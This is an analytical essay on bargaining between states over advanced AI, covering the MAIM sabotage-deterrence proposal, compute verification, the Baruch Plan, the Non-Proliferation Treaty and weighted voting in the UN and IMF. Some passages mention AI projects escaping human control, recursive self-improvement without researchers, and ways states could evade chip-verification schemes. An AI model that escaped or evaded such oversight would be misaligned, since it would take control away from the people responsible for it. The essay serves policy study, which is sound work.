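In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a way to limit such shifts without relying on the leader's promises. They argue that states will sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give one state dominance or to escape human control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and say it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.

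In bargaining terms, MAIM is the claim that sabotage keeps the disagreement point balanced. Neither state can expect to win a race that the other can always interrupt, so a lead in AI brings little extra bargaining power. In the four-period example, sabotage would keep the weakening state's chance from falling. If that chance stayed at 50%, peace could yield up to 2.4 units.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder that begins with espionage and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. It continues with open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities. They consider defence impractical for now because data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and building underground could take three to five times as long and still leave a project open to hackers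 and disloyal staff.

They recommend that states keep the standoff stable by making the escalation ladder clear to each other, putting large data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify those centres. Inspections would help states avoid targeting ordinary commercial services. They regard the standoff as temporary and expect it to encourage states to develop better verification.

The threat works only if several conditions hold at once. Two of them, from Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are that China prefers risking war to American domination and that the United States prefers conceding some AI development to a war with China. If either government doubts the other's preferences, it has reason to test them, and the private information problem returns.

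Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would deter anyone. A state would lose its programme whether it stopped voluntarily or carried on until a rival destroyed it, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that protecting a project against sabotage would slow it down and reveal the state's intentions. That may be true, but MAIM would then rely more on prevention than on deterrence. The sabotage would have to succeed, perhaps repeatedly, against a state that was learning to defend itself.

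Another weakness is that states may have too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja report David Abecassis's objection that a recursion might take only days or weeks. They answer that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines. Other critics doubt that states could tell who had carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM can work even if the attacker is unknown, because it depends on stopping a project rather than retaliating afterwards. But a victim could still retaliate against the wrong country.

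Defenders of MAIM also argue that many complaints about it, such as the danger of acting on poor intelligence, apply to any race for superintelligence. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the danger would disappear if nobody talked about sabotage, but it doesn't show that open threats would reduce it. The leading state's AI may also be better at both sabotage and defence, so a balance isn't guaranteed. The state behind could lose its ability to interrupt the race just when it needed it.

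Some researchers at the think tank RAND recommend making AI programmes harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want a more resilient AI ecosystem to deter conflict. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the four-period example, better protection could prevent war by cutting the weakening state's present chance of success from 50% to 30%. War would then be worth only 1.1 units to that state, less than the 1.2 it can get from peace. But resilience keeps the peace by reducing the weaker state's bargaining power, which MAIM tries to preserve, so the resulting settlement would probably be more lopsided.

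### Growth in step

Two states could instead agree to grow at matching rates, so that neither pulls far ahead. Forethought describes this as a repeated game in which each side answers small violations with small retaliation. The agreement can hold only if each side can observe the other's capabilities, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation.

The second requirement is the hardest to meet. Fearon compares states with a large first-strike advantage to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again doesn't restrain them, because the victim won't be there to retaliate. For the same reason, growing at the same pace won't secure a deal if one secret breakthrough could give either side a decisive advantage. But the four-period example suggests that the two sides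 need not stay exactly equal in power, since a slow shift is tolerable if the rising state compensates the other as it happens.

Forethought also suggests building AI systems that would enforce a treaty even against their own governments, but each side would still have to check what the other's system was really built to do.

### What inspectors could detect

Agreements to grow at the same pace or to limit who may build what depend on verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assess how well governments could monitor each other if both sides accepted inspections but might still try to cheat. They are more confident that governments could count chips than that they could learn what the chips are being used for.

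| Question | How inspectors could answer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Are declared chips still in place? | Count them and install cameras, which is possible now | Requires physical access and misses undeclared chips |
| Where is each chip? | Have chips report their location by exchanging timed signals with servers | A state that extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Are there secret data centres? | Track chips from the factory onwards | Smuggling, and training spread across small sites |
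| Is a known site training a large model? | Limit its data connections, or rerun samples of its declared work | Rerunning work requires a data centre that both sides trust |
| Is the model under test the one in use? | Compare the two inside a protected part of the chip | Present chips may not withstand an attack by a state |

Limiting data connections is among the more promising methods. Training a model across many sites requires sending far more data between them than answering users' questions in text does. Inspectors could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but restrict the group's connection to the outside. The group could still serve users but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. This would need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

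Secret sites are harder to rule out. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. The lowest plausible estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 290,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 58 sites of that size if each chip were an H100. A treaty that began by counting declared chips would miss the smuggled chips unless the Chinese government declared them or inspectors found them another way.

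Interviews and whistleblower protections could reveal some of what equipment misses. But Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of the technical methods still needed years of research. Limits on training compute also become less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer chips. Testing the models is an imperfect substitute, because researchers do not yet know how to measure many of the properties that a treaty might cover.

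Inspection can also expose the secrets that states most want to protect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so similar, and so closely connected, that checking one means looking into the other. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military systems recognisable. Inspectors would then have less to search, provided states did not hide military work in civilian systems.

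### Renegotiation and merged functions

Staged renegotiation, which starts with a deal for a limited period, helps when states don't know what AI will be worth, but works poorly when power is shifting between them. In the four-period example, the weakening state fights because it expects new terms in the second period. States could also start racing to build strength years before the renegotiation deadline, since each can foresee the other's preparations.

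A review like the Antarctic Treaty's 30-year review may be a partial remedy, because the existing terms can stay in force if the parties fail to agree on new ones. The weaker side can then fall back on the old terms, but only if the stronger side is still willing to honour them. The Antarctic signatories also had less reason to fear that one of them would use the 30 years to become strong enough to dominate the others.

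A more ambitious remedy is for states to merge functions they would otherwise carry out alone. Forethought points to the European Union, whose members gradually combined trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make conflict less thinkable. Rival powers could similarly develop frontier AI together or build a joint force to enforce their agreement. In the past, states would have had reason to try to seize control of any enforcer strong enough to be credible. Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI could make such a force resistant to tampering and easy to check, but this would require better verification than anyone has today.

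Merging also makes a break more damaging, but whether this protects both states depends on which one would be harmed. In the four-period example, raising the cost of war for the weakening state alone keeps the peace only once that cost reaches a full unit, ten times the original figure. But the rising state can then take all the income after the first period, because its partner would lose more by fighting than by giving in. A merger protects the weaker state better if a break would also deprive the stronger one of something it could not quickly replace, such as a supply of chips or refined minerals. European governments had decades to build up that kind of dependence, but a state that expects to be overtaken in AI within a few years may not wait for it.

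## The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered in the Baruch Plan to give them up under certain conditions. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, rejected those conditions. This is probably the closest precedent for negotiating a settlement between the leader in a dangerous technology and the state most likely to catch up. In 1968, when both countries had large arsenals, they backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to keep most other states from having nuclear weapons and has partly done so.

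### An owner instead of inspectors

The most detailed American plan came from five consultants to the State Department. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the official whose committee appointed the consultants, and David Lilienthal, their chairman. The consultants began by looking for a good inspection system and concluded that inspection alone could not work.

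The main difficulty was that making reactor fuel involves much of the same work as making bomb material. If governments did that work themselves and merely promised not to build bombs, everyone else would have to rely on their good faith. A single government-run enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspection would be too dreary to attract the experts it required. Inspectors also could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

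Barnard and colleagues proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous activities itself, including uranium mines, weapons research and plants that made bomb material. States could still run power stations and research reactors under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what a government intended, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would be a violation.

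The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries that hosted them. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one state seized those on its territory, others could seize theirs. They were trying to equalise the disagreement point, so that no state would gain much by ending the agreement.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the plan also relied on denaturing, adding another isotope to reactor fuel in the hope of making it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that a skilled state might reverse the process. Other scientists criticised the idea soon after publication, and it never became a dependable safeguard.

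### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. His biggest addition, in his speech of 14 June 1946, was a demand for swift and certain penalties that no great power could veto (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. Automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

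Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was irrelevant because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council approved. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was essential, and Zaidi and Dafoe think this left him little room to compromise.

Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the controls and penalties were working. The consultants had left the date of disarmament to negotiation.

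Zaidi and Dafoe criticise Baruch's plan for beginning with a survey of Soviet resources while the United States gave up little. But the earlier and more conciliatory plan by Barnard and colleagues had also made control of raw materials the Authority's first task, so it already contained much of what put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of information and monitor compliance, and the veto would still apply.

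### Who took the risk at each stage

| Stage | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| First steps | The USSR reveals its uranium while the US keeps its bombs | The same | The US destroys its bombs before anyone can check for a Soviet programme |
| Middle | The US shares know-how and the Authority takes over plants, but the USSR may still face American bombs | The same, and the USSR also faces penalties it cannot veto | The US depends on committees whose work the USSR can block |
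| Last step | The US gives up its bombs at a date still to be negotiated | The US gives up its bombs once controls and penalties work | None, because disarmament came first |
| Collapse midway | The US is still ahead | The US is still ahead | The US has plants and expertise but no bombs |

The sequencing problem arose because the United States had bombs and factories to give up, while the Soviet Union had secrecy. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace told Truman that the Soviets had only two cards: American ignorance of their technical progress and of their uranium and thorium deposits. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

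Secrecy also cannot be restored. If the deal collapsed after the survey, the United States would still know where the Soviet facilities were and would still have the bombs to attack them. Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that a breakdown at any point in the transition would leave their country in a favourable position, an assurance that also gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse the deal.

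The American plans carried some risk for the United States too. Acheson's committee estimated that the theory disclosed during the talks could save a well-equipped rival as much as a year of a five-year programme. In later stages, the United States would also have had to share practical knowledge, and it could not take back anything it had disclosed. But Gromyko's sequence would have been much riskier, because the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union had stopped work.

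Smaller steps might have spread the risk more evenly. In December 1945 a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky had proposed letting later stages begin before earlier ones were complete. The two sides might then have exchanged some disarmament for some inspection. Even this would have been awkward, because the United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946 and did not want the Soviet Union to know how few it had.

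The commission voted on Baruch's proposal at the end of December 1946. Ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the plan needed Soviet cooperation, observers understood the abstentions as an effective veto. *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

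### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think that failure was overdetermined, meaning that removing any one cause would probably not have saved the talks.

The terms were clearly bad for the Soviet Union. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs for most of the transition. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice, and the ten votes for Baruch's plan gave little reason to doubt this. A fairer sequence would have answered some of these complaints, but it would not have solved the problem of inspection. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have helped them choose targets, and Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil.

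There is also good evidence that Stalin would have built a bomb whatever the terms. He committed fully to the project after August 1945 and did not seem to fear an arms race. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, discusses papers from Stalin's files, mostly about the last three months of 1946. According to the introduction to the Digital Archive's collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

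Stalin's policy may still have depended on American behaviour. Gromyko also recalled that Stalin expected Truman to keep his weapons. If that is right, Stalin built a bomb partly because he did not believe the American promise to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

American leaders were also half-hearted. Truman lost interest by mid-1946, as disputes with the Soviet Union multiplied. Baruch's team preferred no deal to further concessions because they expected the United States to dominate in atomic weapons for decades. OSTI adds that the United States was rapidly reducing its conventional forces and wanted the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe. By the middle of the year, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

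Support for international control had been more serious a few months earlier. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had urged an approach to the Soviet Union in September 1945. But the detailed plan was not ready until March 1946, a month after reports of Soviet atomic spies had alarmed the American public. Wartime secrecy contributed to the delay, because most people who might have worked on a plan learned of the bomb only when it destroyed Hiroshima.

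Secrecy also distorted the American view of what would happen without a deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which outsiders could not assess. In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules made it harder for them to challenge his estimate. A leading state will demand much better terms if it expects to keep its monopoly for twenty years rather than four.

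Better information might not have brought an agreement, however. Zaidi and Dafoe think an American preventive strike could have become a realistic option if the United States had judged the Soviet programme more alarming and known more about its sites. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its facilities. American ignorance may have made the talks less urgent and war less likely.

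Of these explanations, Soviet determination seems the hardest to overcome by redrafting the plan. But the United States was also unwilling to disarm before it had inspections that Stalin would not allow. By mid-1946 there may have been no bargaining range. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that creating one would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power, fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

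### The treaty that partly held

By the 1960s neither superpower could stop the other from having nuclear weapons, but both wanted to keep other states from getting them. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical draft treaties in 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

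The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that they are not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept such inspections, although they have voluntarily opened some civil facilities to them.

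In return for agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons, the other states received two promises. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits other members to help them develop it if they can. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race. It sets no deadline and no number of warheads to dismantle.

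The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided the sequencing problem of 1946 by not requiring the nuclear-armed states to disarm before the others accepted inspection, or at any fixed point afterwards. Most of the others could accept this because they had no bomb to give up and little prospect of building one soon. Many also relied on an ally's nuclear protection, and each state that gave up the option of building a bomb benefited from its neighbours' promises to do the same.

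About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though France and China joined only in 1992. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. The first three acquired nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, which is close to the four months that Finke recommends for an AI agreement. North Korea's example suggests that notice helps only if the other members are prepared to act during the notice period.

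Still, only ten of the dozens of states that could have built nuclear weapons have done so, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. Vermeer counts this as an unequivocal success for nuclear governance. The treaty was only partly responsible, since alliances and direct pressure also mattered. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes.

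Offering civil nuclear technology as an incentive proved risky. Atoms for Peace, the American programme that began sharing this technology in 1953, probably sped up the spread of weapons, as Vermeer notes, though it also helped create the present control system. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to trade with India even though it had never signed the treaty, which weakened the claim that civil technology was a reward for renouncing the bomb.

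Inspection had gaps too. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while it was a party to the treaty, and the IAEA discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors had concentrated on the sites Iraq declared. The agency later introduced a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it.

The most persistent complaint about the treaty is that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. The world's nuclear stockpiles kept growing until the mid-1980s, when they reached about 70,000 warheads. They have since fallen to roughly 12,000, a large reduction but still far from disarmament. Defenders of the nuclear powers can reply that Article VI requires negotiation, not a particular result. Critics answer that inspectors check whether the weaker states comply, while nobody can enforce the nuclear powers'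 obligations.

The weaker states also gave up some of their leverage. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent in exchange for further disarmament commitments and a stronger review process. They could instead have insisted on another fixed term and made each renewal depend on warhead cuts, but this would have risked losing their neighbours' promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 2017 many of them supported a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state had joined it when it took effect in 2021.

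### How far the comparison holds for AI

Both nuclear bargains relied on a scarce material. Barnard and colleagues thought control was possible because large-scale atomic energy required uranium. They wrote that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could be made from clay or iron. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but they have many harmless uses, and a trained model is a file that people can copy. Nuclear tests and missile deployments are also easier to observe from outside than a training run.

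The failure of denaturing is a warning for AI plans that rely on chips to report or limit their own use. States would be unwise to settle a treaty's terms before such chips have withstood serious attempts to break them.

AI's civilian value makes it harder to renounce than nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the economic value of atomic energy was still unclear in the 1940s, whereas AI is already used in many industries. A state that gave up nuclear weapons could still generate nuclear power, but one that gave up the most capable AI might lose income as well as military power. The leading state would therefore have more to offer, and a promise like Article IV could be worth much more. Such a promise could also be more dangerous, because access to a very capable general model might provide many of the abilities the treaty was meant to withhold.

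Governments owned and funded the early nuclear programmes, so the American government could offer to hand over its own plants, but private companies own most of the compute and the leading AI models today. An international authority like the one proposed in 1946 would have to acquire assets from some of the world's largest companies, or at least license their use. Even Baruch, who was dealing with a much smaller industry, was reluctant to put all mining and refining under international ownership.

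AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology did. The talks from Baruch's speech to the vote lasted about six and a half months, nearly as long as the average lag of Chinese AI models behind American ones. Barnard and colleagues expected their transition to take years. A similar timetable for AI could be out of date before its middle stages were reached. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also take effect in stages.

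Nuclear weapons also add little security beyond the number a state needs to retaliate after an attack. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could therefore freeze the list of nuclear-weapon states as of 1967 without leaving the other states further behind each year. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau like this for AI. If an AI treaty froze the list of permitted builders while their systems kept improving, the other states would be giving up more each year.

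The leader's smaller advantage is the one respect in which an AI settlement may be easier to negotiate than the Baruch Plan. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so it and the Soviet Union could not make matching concessions at the same time. The United States and China both have advanced models, chips and data centres. Zaidi and Dafoe think that equal power would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find in 1946, and near-equality might help now. Each country could, for instance, open one large data centre to the other's inspectors on the same day. The exchange would still be uneven, because China has far less compute and one site would be a larger share of its total.

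## Vetoes and weighted votes

The veto that Baruch attacked in 1946 was only a year old. The great powers had written it into the United Nations Charter so that nobody could outvote them on matters of war and peace. An AI settlement would face the same difficulty, because no treaty can foresee every dispute. The members would need a way to decide later whether a state had cheated, for example, or whether to ban a new kind of system.

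Strong states rarely agree to decide such things by one vote each. They have usually asked for one or more of these protections:

- A veto lets one member stop a decision however many others support it.
- Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, for example by money contributed.
- A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority, such as two-thirds or 85% of the votes.

A member with a large share of the votes has a veto when the threshold for a decision is high enough. With 30% of the votes, it can block a decision that needs three-quarters, but not one that needs a simple majority.

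Founders grant these privileges because a strong state may stay out if it expects to lose by joining. Suppose membership is worth 10 units to a great power, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the others will vote for something that harms it by 150 units. On average it would lose 5 units by joining, so it stays out. With a veto over that kind of decision, membership is worth 10 units again. The other members give up the power to coerce it on those decisions, but they would not have had that power if it had stayed out. They lose more if the veto also covers matters on which the great power would have accepted being outvoted.

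The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, required unanimity for most decisions, so every member of its Council could block them. The United States Senate still rejected membership, partly because it feared that the League would draw the country into wars. The UN's founders limited the veto to the five states whose absence they feared most.

### The veto at San Francisco

The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drafted a plan for the UN at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in the autumn of 1944. They agreed on a Security Council of eleven members, five of them permanent, but not on how it would vote, so the published plan left the voting rule open. The Soviet Union wanted each permanent member to be able to block any decision, even about its own disputes. The Americans and the British thought a state should not vote on its own disputes.

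Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the Security Council's voting rules at Yalta in February 1945. Any seven votes would decide a matter of procedure. Everything else needed seven votes that included all five permanent members. A state involved in a dispute had to abstain while the Council tried to settle it peacefully, but it could vote on sanctions and force, so a permanent member could always block their use against itself.

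Fifty states met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to write the UN Charter, and about twenty of them tried to narrow the veto. Their best-known spokesman was Herbert Evatt, Australia's external affairs minister (Moreen Dee, in *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*). A cable from the Department of External Affairs to Australian diplomats (1945) set out his two main demands on the veto, which were that it apply only to enforcement and that no single great power be able to block changes to the Charter. Under his proposal, a change would pass if two-thirds of the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, approved it twice, with three of the five permanent members of the Security Council in favour.

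Evatt accepted a veto over the use of force because the great powers would have to supply most of the troops, but he told reporters that he opposed "a veto on a talking match". The great powers answered that talk could lead to force, because an investigation might begin a chain of events that ended in military action. They wanted to be able to stop that chain at the start.

The conference voted on Australia's amendment, which would have removed the veto from peaceful settlement, on the night of 12 June. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, reported ten votes in favour, twenty against, fifteen abstentions and five absences. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba were among the supporters. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, although they had declared support for Australia's general position, and Evatt took this as a sign that most of the conference agreed with him. But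 amendments needed a two-thirds majority, and even if all fifteen abstaining states had voted with Australia, the result of 25 to 20 would have fallen short.

In an earlier cable to Chifley, Evatt had expected most countries to yield under great pressure and hope for improvement later. The pressure was fairly open. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told the smaller states that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He tore up a copy of the draft as he spoke. In a lecture two years later, Evatt recalled "hatchet-men" who had tried to influence committee votes, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Evatt Calls Veto Power Dangerous* (1947). Some Latin American governments resented the suggestion that they had abstained under pressure.

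The threat was credible, at least on enforcement. Dee writes that Evatt himself knew American congressional support would vanish without a veto, and that the Soviet Union was determined to have one. It is less clear that the great powers needed as broad a veto as they got. Some American and British delegates also wanted a narrower one, and the Soviet Union eventually dropped its demand for the power to block even discussion of a dispute.

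The small states did better on the powers of the General Assembly. The great powers had wanted to confine the Assembly largely to general principles. Under the final Charter, it can discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations, except on disputes that the Council is handling. Article 51 lets states defend themselves and each other until the Council acts, which reassured Australia and the Latin American countries that a veto could not leave them defenceless.

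Evatt (1945), *Evatt to Makin*, counts 26 of Australia's 38 amendments as adopted in some form or made unnecessary by the conference. The University of San Francisco's *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference* concludes that the smaller nations generally failed to restrict the great powers. Evatt's count is generous because it gives a minor wording change the same weight as the veto. The small states gained much influence over what the UN could discuss but very little over what it could enforce.

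### Quotas at Bretton Woods

A year earlier, in July 1944, delegates from 44 countries had met at Bretton Woods in New Hampshire to found the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. Members' votes in both would depend mainly on how much money they paid in.

The British economist John Maynard Keynes had instead proposed an international clearing union. Each country would have an overdraft in a new currency, the bancor. It could use a quarter of its quota each year without conditions until it owed half the quota. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury preferred a fund of gold and national currencies that could attach conditions to its loans. In a comparison quoted by the Center for Financial Stability, an American think tank, Keynes saw the IMF as a health spa that every country should visit at some point, while White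 saw it as an emergency ward.

The choice mattered most to the United States, which expected to be the main lender. Its exposure under Keynes's plan would have depended on how much other countries overdrew, while White's plan limited its losses to what it had paid in. The United States also had the stronger bargaining position, because it held almost 60% of the world's monetary gold, according to Swiss Derivatives Review's *Bretton Woods Transcripts Discovered* (2013). Britain was short of dollars. Lionel Robbins, one of its delegates, said it had accepted hard American terms because it needed the cash, according to PBS, the American broadcaster. The IMF followed White's plan in most respects.

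Each member's quota would set its contribution, how much it could normally borrow and most of its votes. In April 1943 White had asked a Treasury economist for a formula to calculate the quotas, and told him what results it should give. The United States was to get about $2.9 billion, Britain about half as much, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less than the Soviet Union. These were the "Big Four" of the wartime alliance, in the order that Roosevelt wanted. The American figure was also convenient because the Treasury already held roughly that much in another fund and could contribute it without asking Congress for more.

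After four days and dozens of attempts, the economist arrived at a formula that came close. It added 2% of national income, 5% of gold and dollar reserves, 10% of average imports and 10% of the largest variation in exports. It then increased the total by the ratio of exports to national income. A country with an income of $10 billion, reserves of $1 billion, imports and exports of $1 billion each, and exports that varied by $500 million would start with $400 million (200 + 50 + 100 + 50). Its exports were a tenth of its income, so its quota would be a tenth higher, at $440 million.

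No honest use of the formula could have put China ahead of France. China's figure was $350 million, and France's would have been at least $700 million, so the Treasury left France out of its first list. In the final agreement, China received $550 million and France $450 million. When Pierre Mendès-France, who led the French delegation, demanded an explanation, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau told him that Roosevelt had promised China fourth place. White kept the formula secret from most delegates, and its author gave the quota committee a rambling twenty-minute talk about the factors he had considered but never revealed how he had combined them.

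South Africa and Venezuela, which had ample reserves, preferred small quotas because members had to pay part of their quota in gold. Linking votes to obligations gives states some reason not to exaggerate their importance.

The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945) gave each member 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota. If all 44 states with quotas had joined, they would have had 99,000 votes in total.

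| Member | Quota, millions of dollars | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,750 | 27,750 | 28.0% |
| United Kingdom | 1,300 | 13,250 | 13.4% |
| Soviet Union | 1,200 | 12,250 | 12.4% |
| China | 550 | 5,750 | 5.8% |
| France | 450 | 4,750 | 4.8% |
| Panama | 0.5 | 255 | 0.3% |

The 250 basic votes helped the smallest members considerably. The American quota was 5,500 times Panama's, but the United States had only 109 times as many votes.

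Changes to quotas needed four-fifths of the votes, so the United States could block them alone. Britain could not, but Britain, Canada, India, Australia, South Africa and New Zealand together had about 25% of the votes, which was enough. Amendments to the Articles needed four-fifths of the votes and the consent of three-fifths of the members. Small states also had a few vetoes. Nobody could change a member's quota without its consent, and any amendment that limited this right, or the right to leave, required every member to agree. A member could leave at any time, with immediate effect.

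The Soviet Union had negotiated hard and won a quota of $1.2 billion, although the formula gave it only $763 million. The Articles also let a country change the official value of its currency freely if this did not affect other members' international transactions, which suited a state that controlled all its own trade. But the Americans and the British insisted that members report their gold holdings, a figure the Soviet government guarded as closely as its military secrets. The Soviet delegates signed the conference's final act, but the Soviet government had not signed the Articles when the deadline for joining as an original member passed at the end of 1945.

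The Soviet Union joined the UN, where it had a veto, but stayed out of the IMF, where on most matters it would not have had one. This would have disappointed White, who considered relations with the Soviet Union far more important than relations with Britain, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Harry Dexter White and the History of Bretton Woods*. Moscow gave no clear explanation at the time. It was withdrawing from contact with the West, and a planned economy had little use for rules about exchange rates. It also had only 12.4% of the IMF votes, too few to block a change in the rules. Its choice fits the idea that vetoes bring in strong states, but the IMF also demanded secrets that the UN did not, and that may have mattered more.

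### What a vote is worth

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose a body has four members with 45, 35, 10 and 10 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The largest member can pass a proposal with the support of any one other member, while the other three can pass one without it only if they all agree. The member with 35 votes therefore has the same voting power as a member with 10.

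The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures this. If members join a coalition one at a time, the pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the threshold. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. Four members can join in 24 different orders. With a threshold of 51, the largest member is pivotal when it joins second or third, which happens in 12 of those orders. Each of the others is pivotal in 4.

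| Votes needed | Member with 45 | Member with 35 | Each member with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 60 | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 70 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 85 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| 91 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

At a threshold of 70, each of the two large members holds a veto, and together they can pass a decision without anyone else. The small members have a fifth of the votes between them but no power. At 85, the large members keep their vetoes but need the support of at least one small member. At 91, everyone has a veto. A small state invited to join such a body should therefore care at least as much about the threshold as about its number of votes. If the two large members were the United States and China, a threshold of 70 would protect each from the other and give the other members no say.

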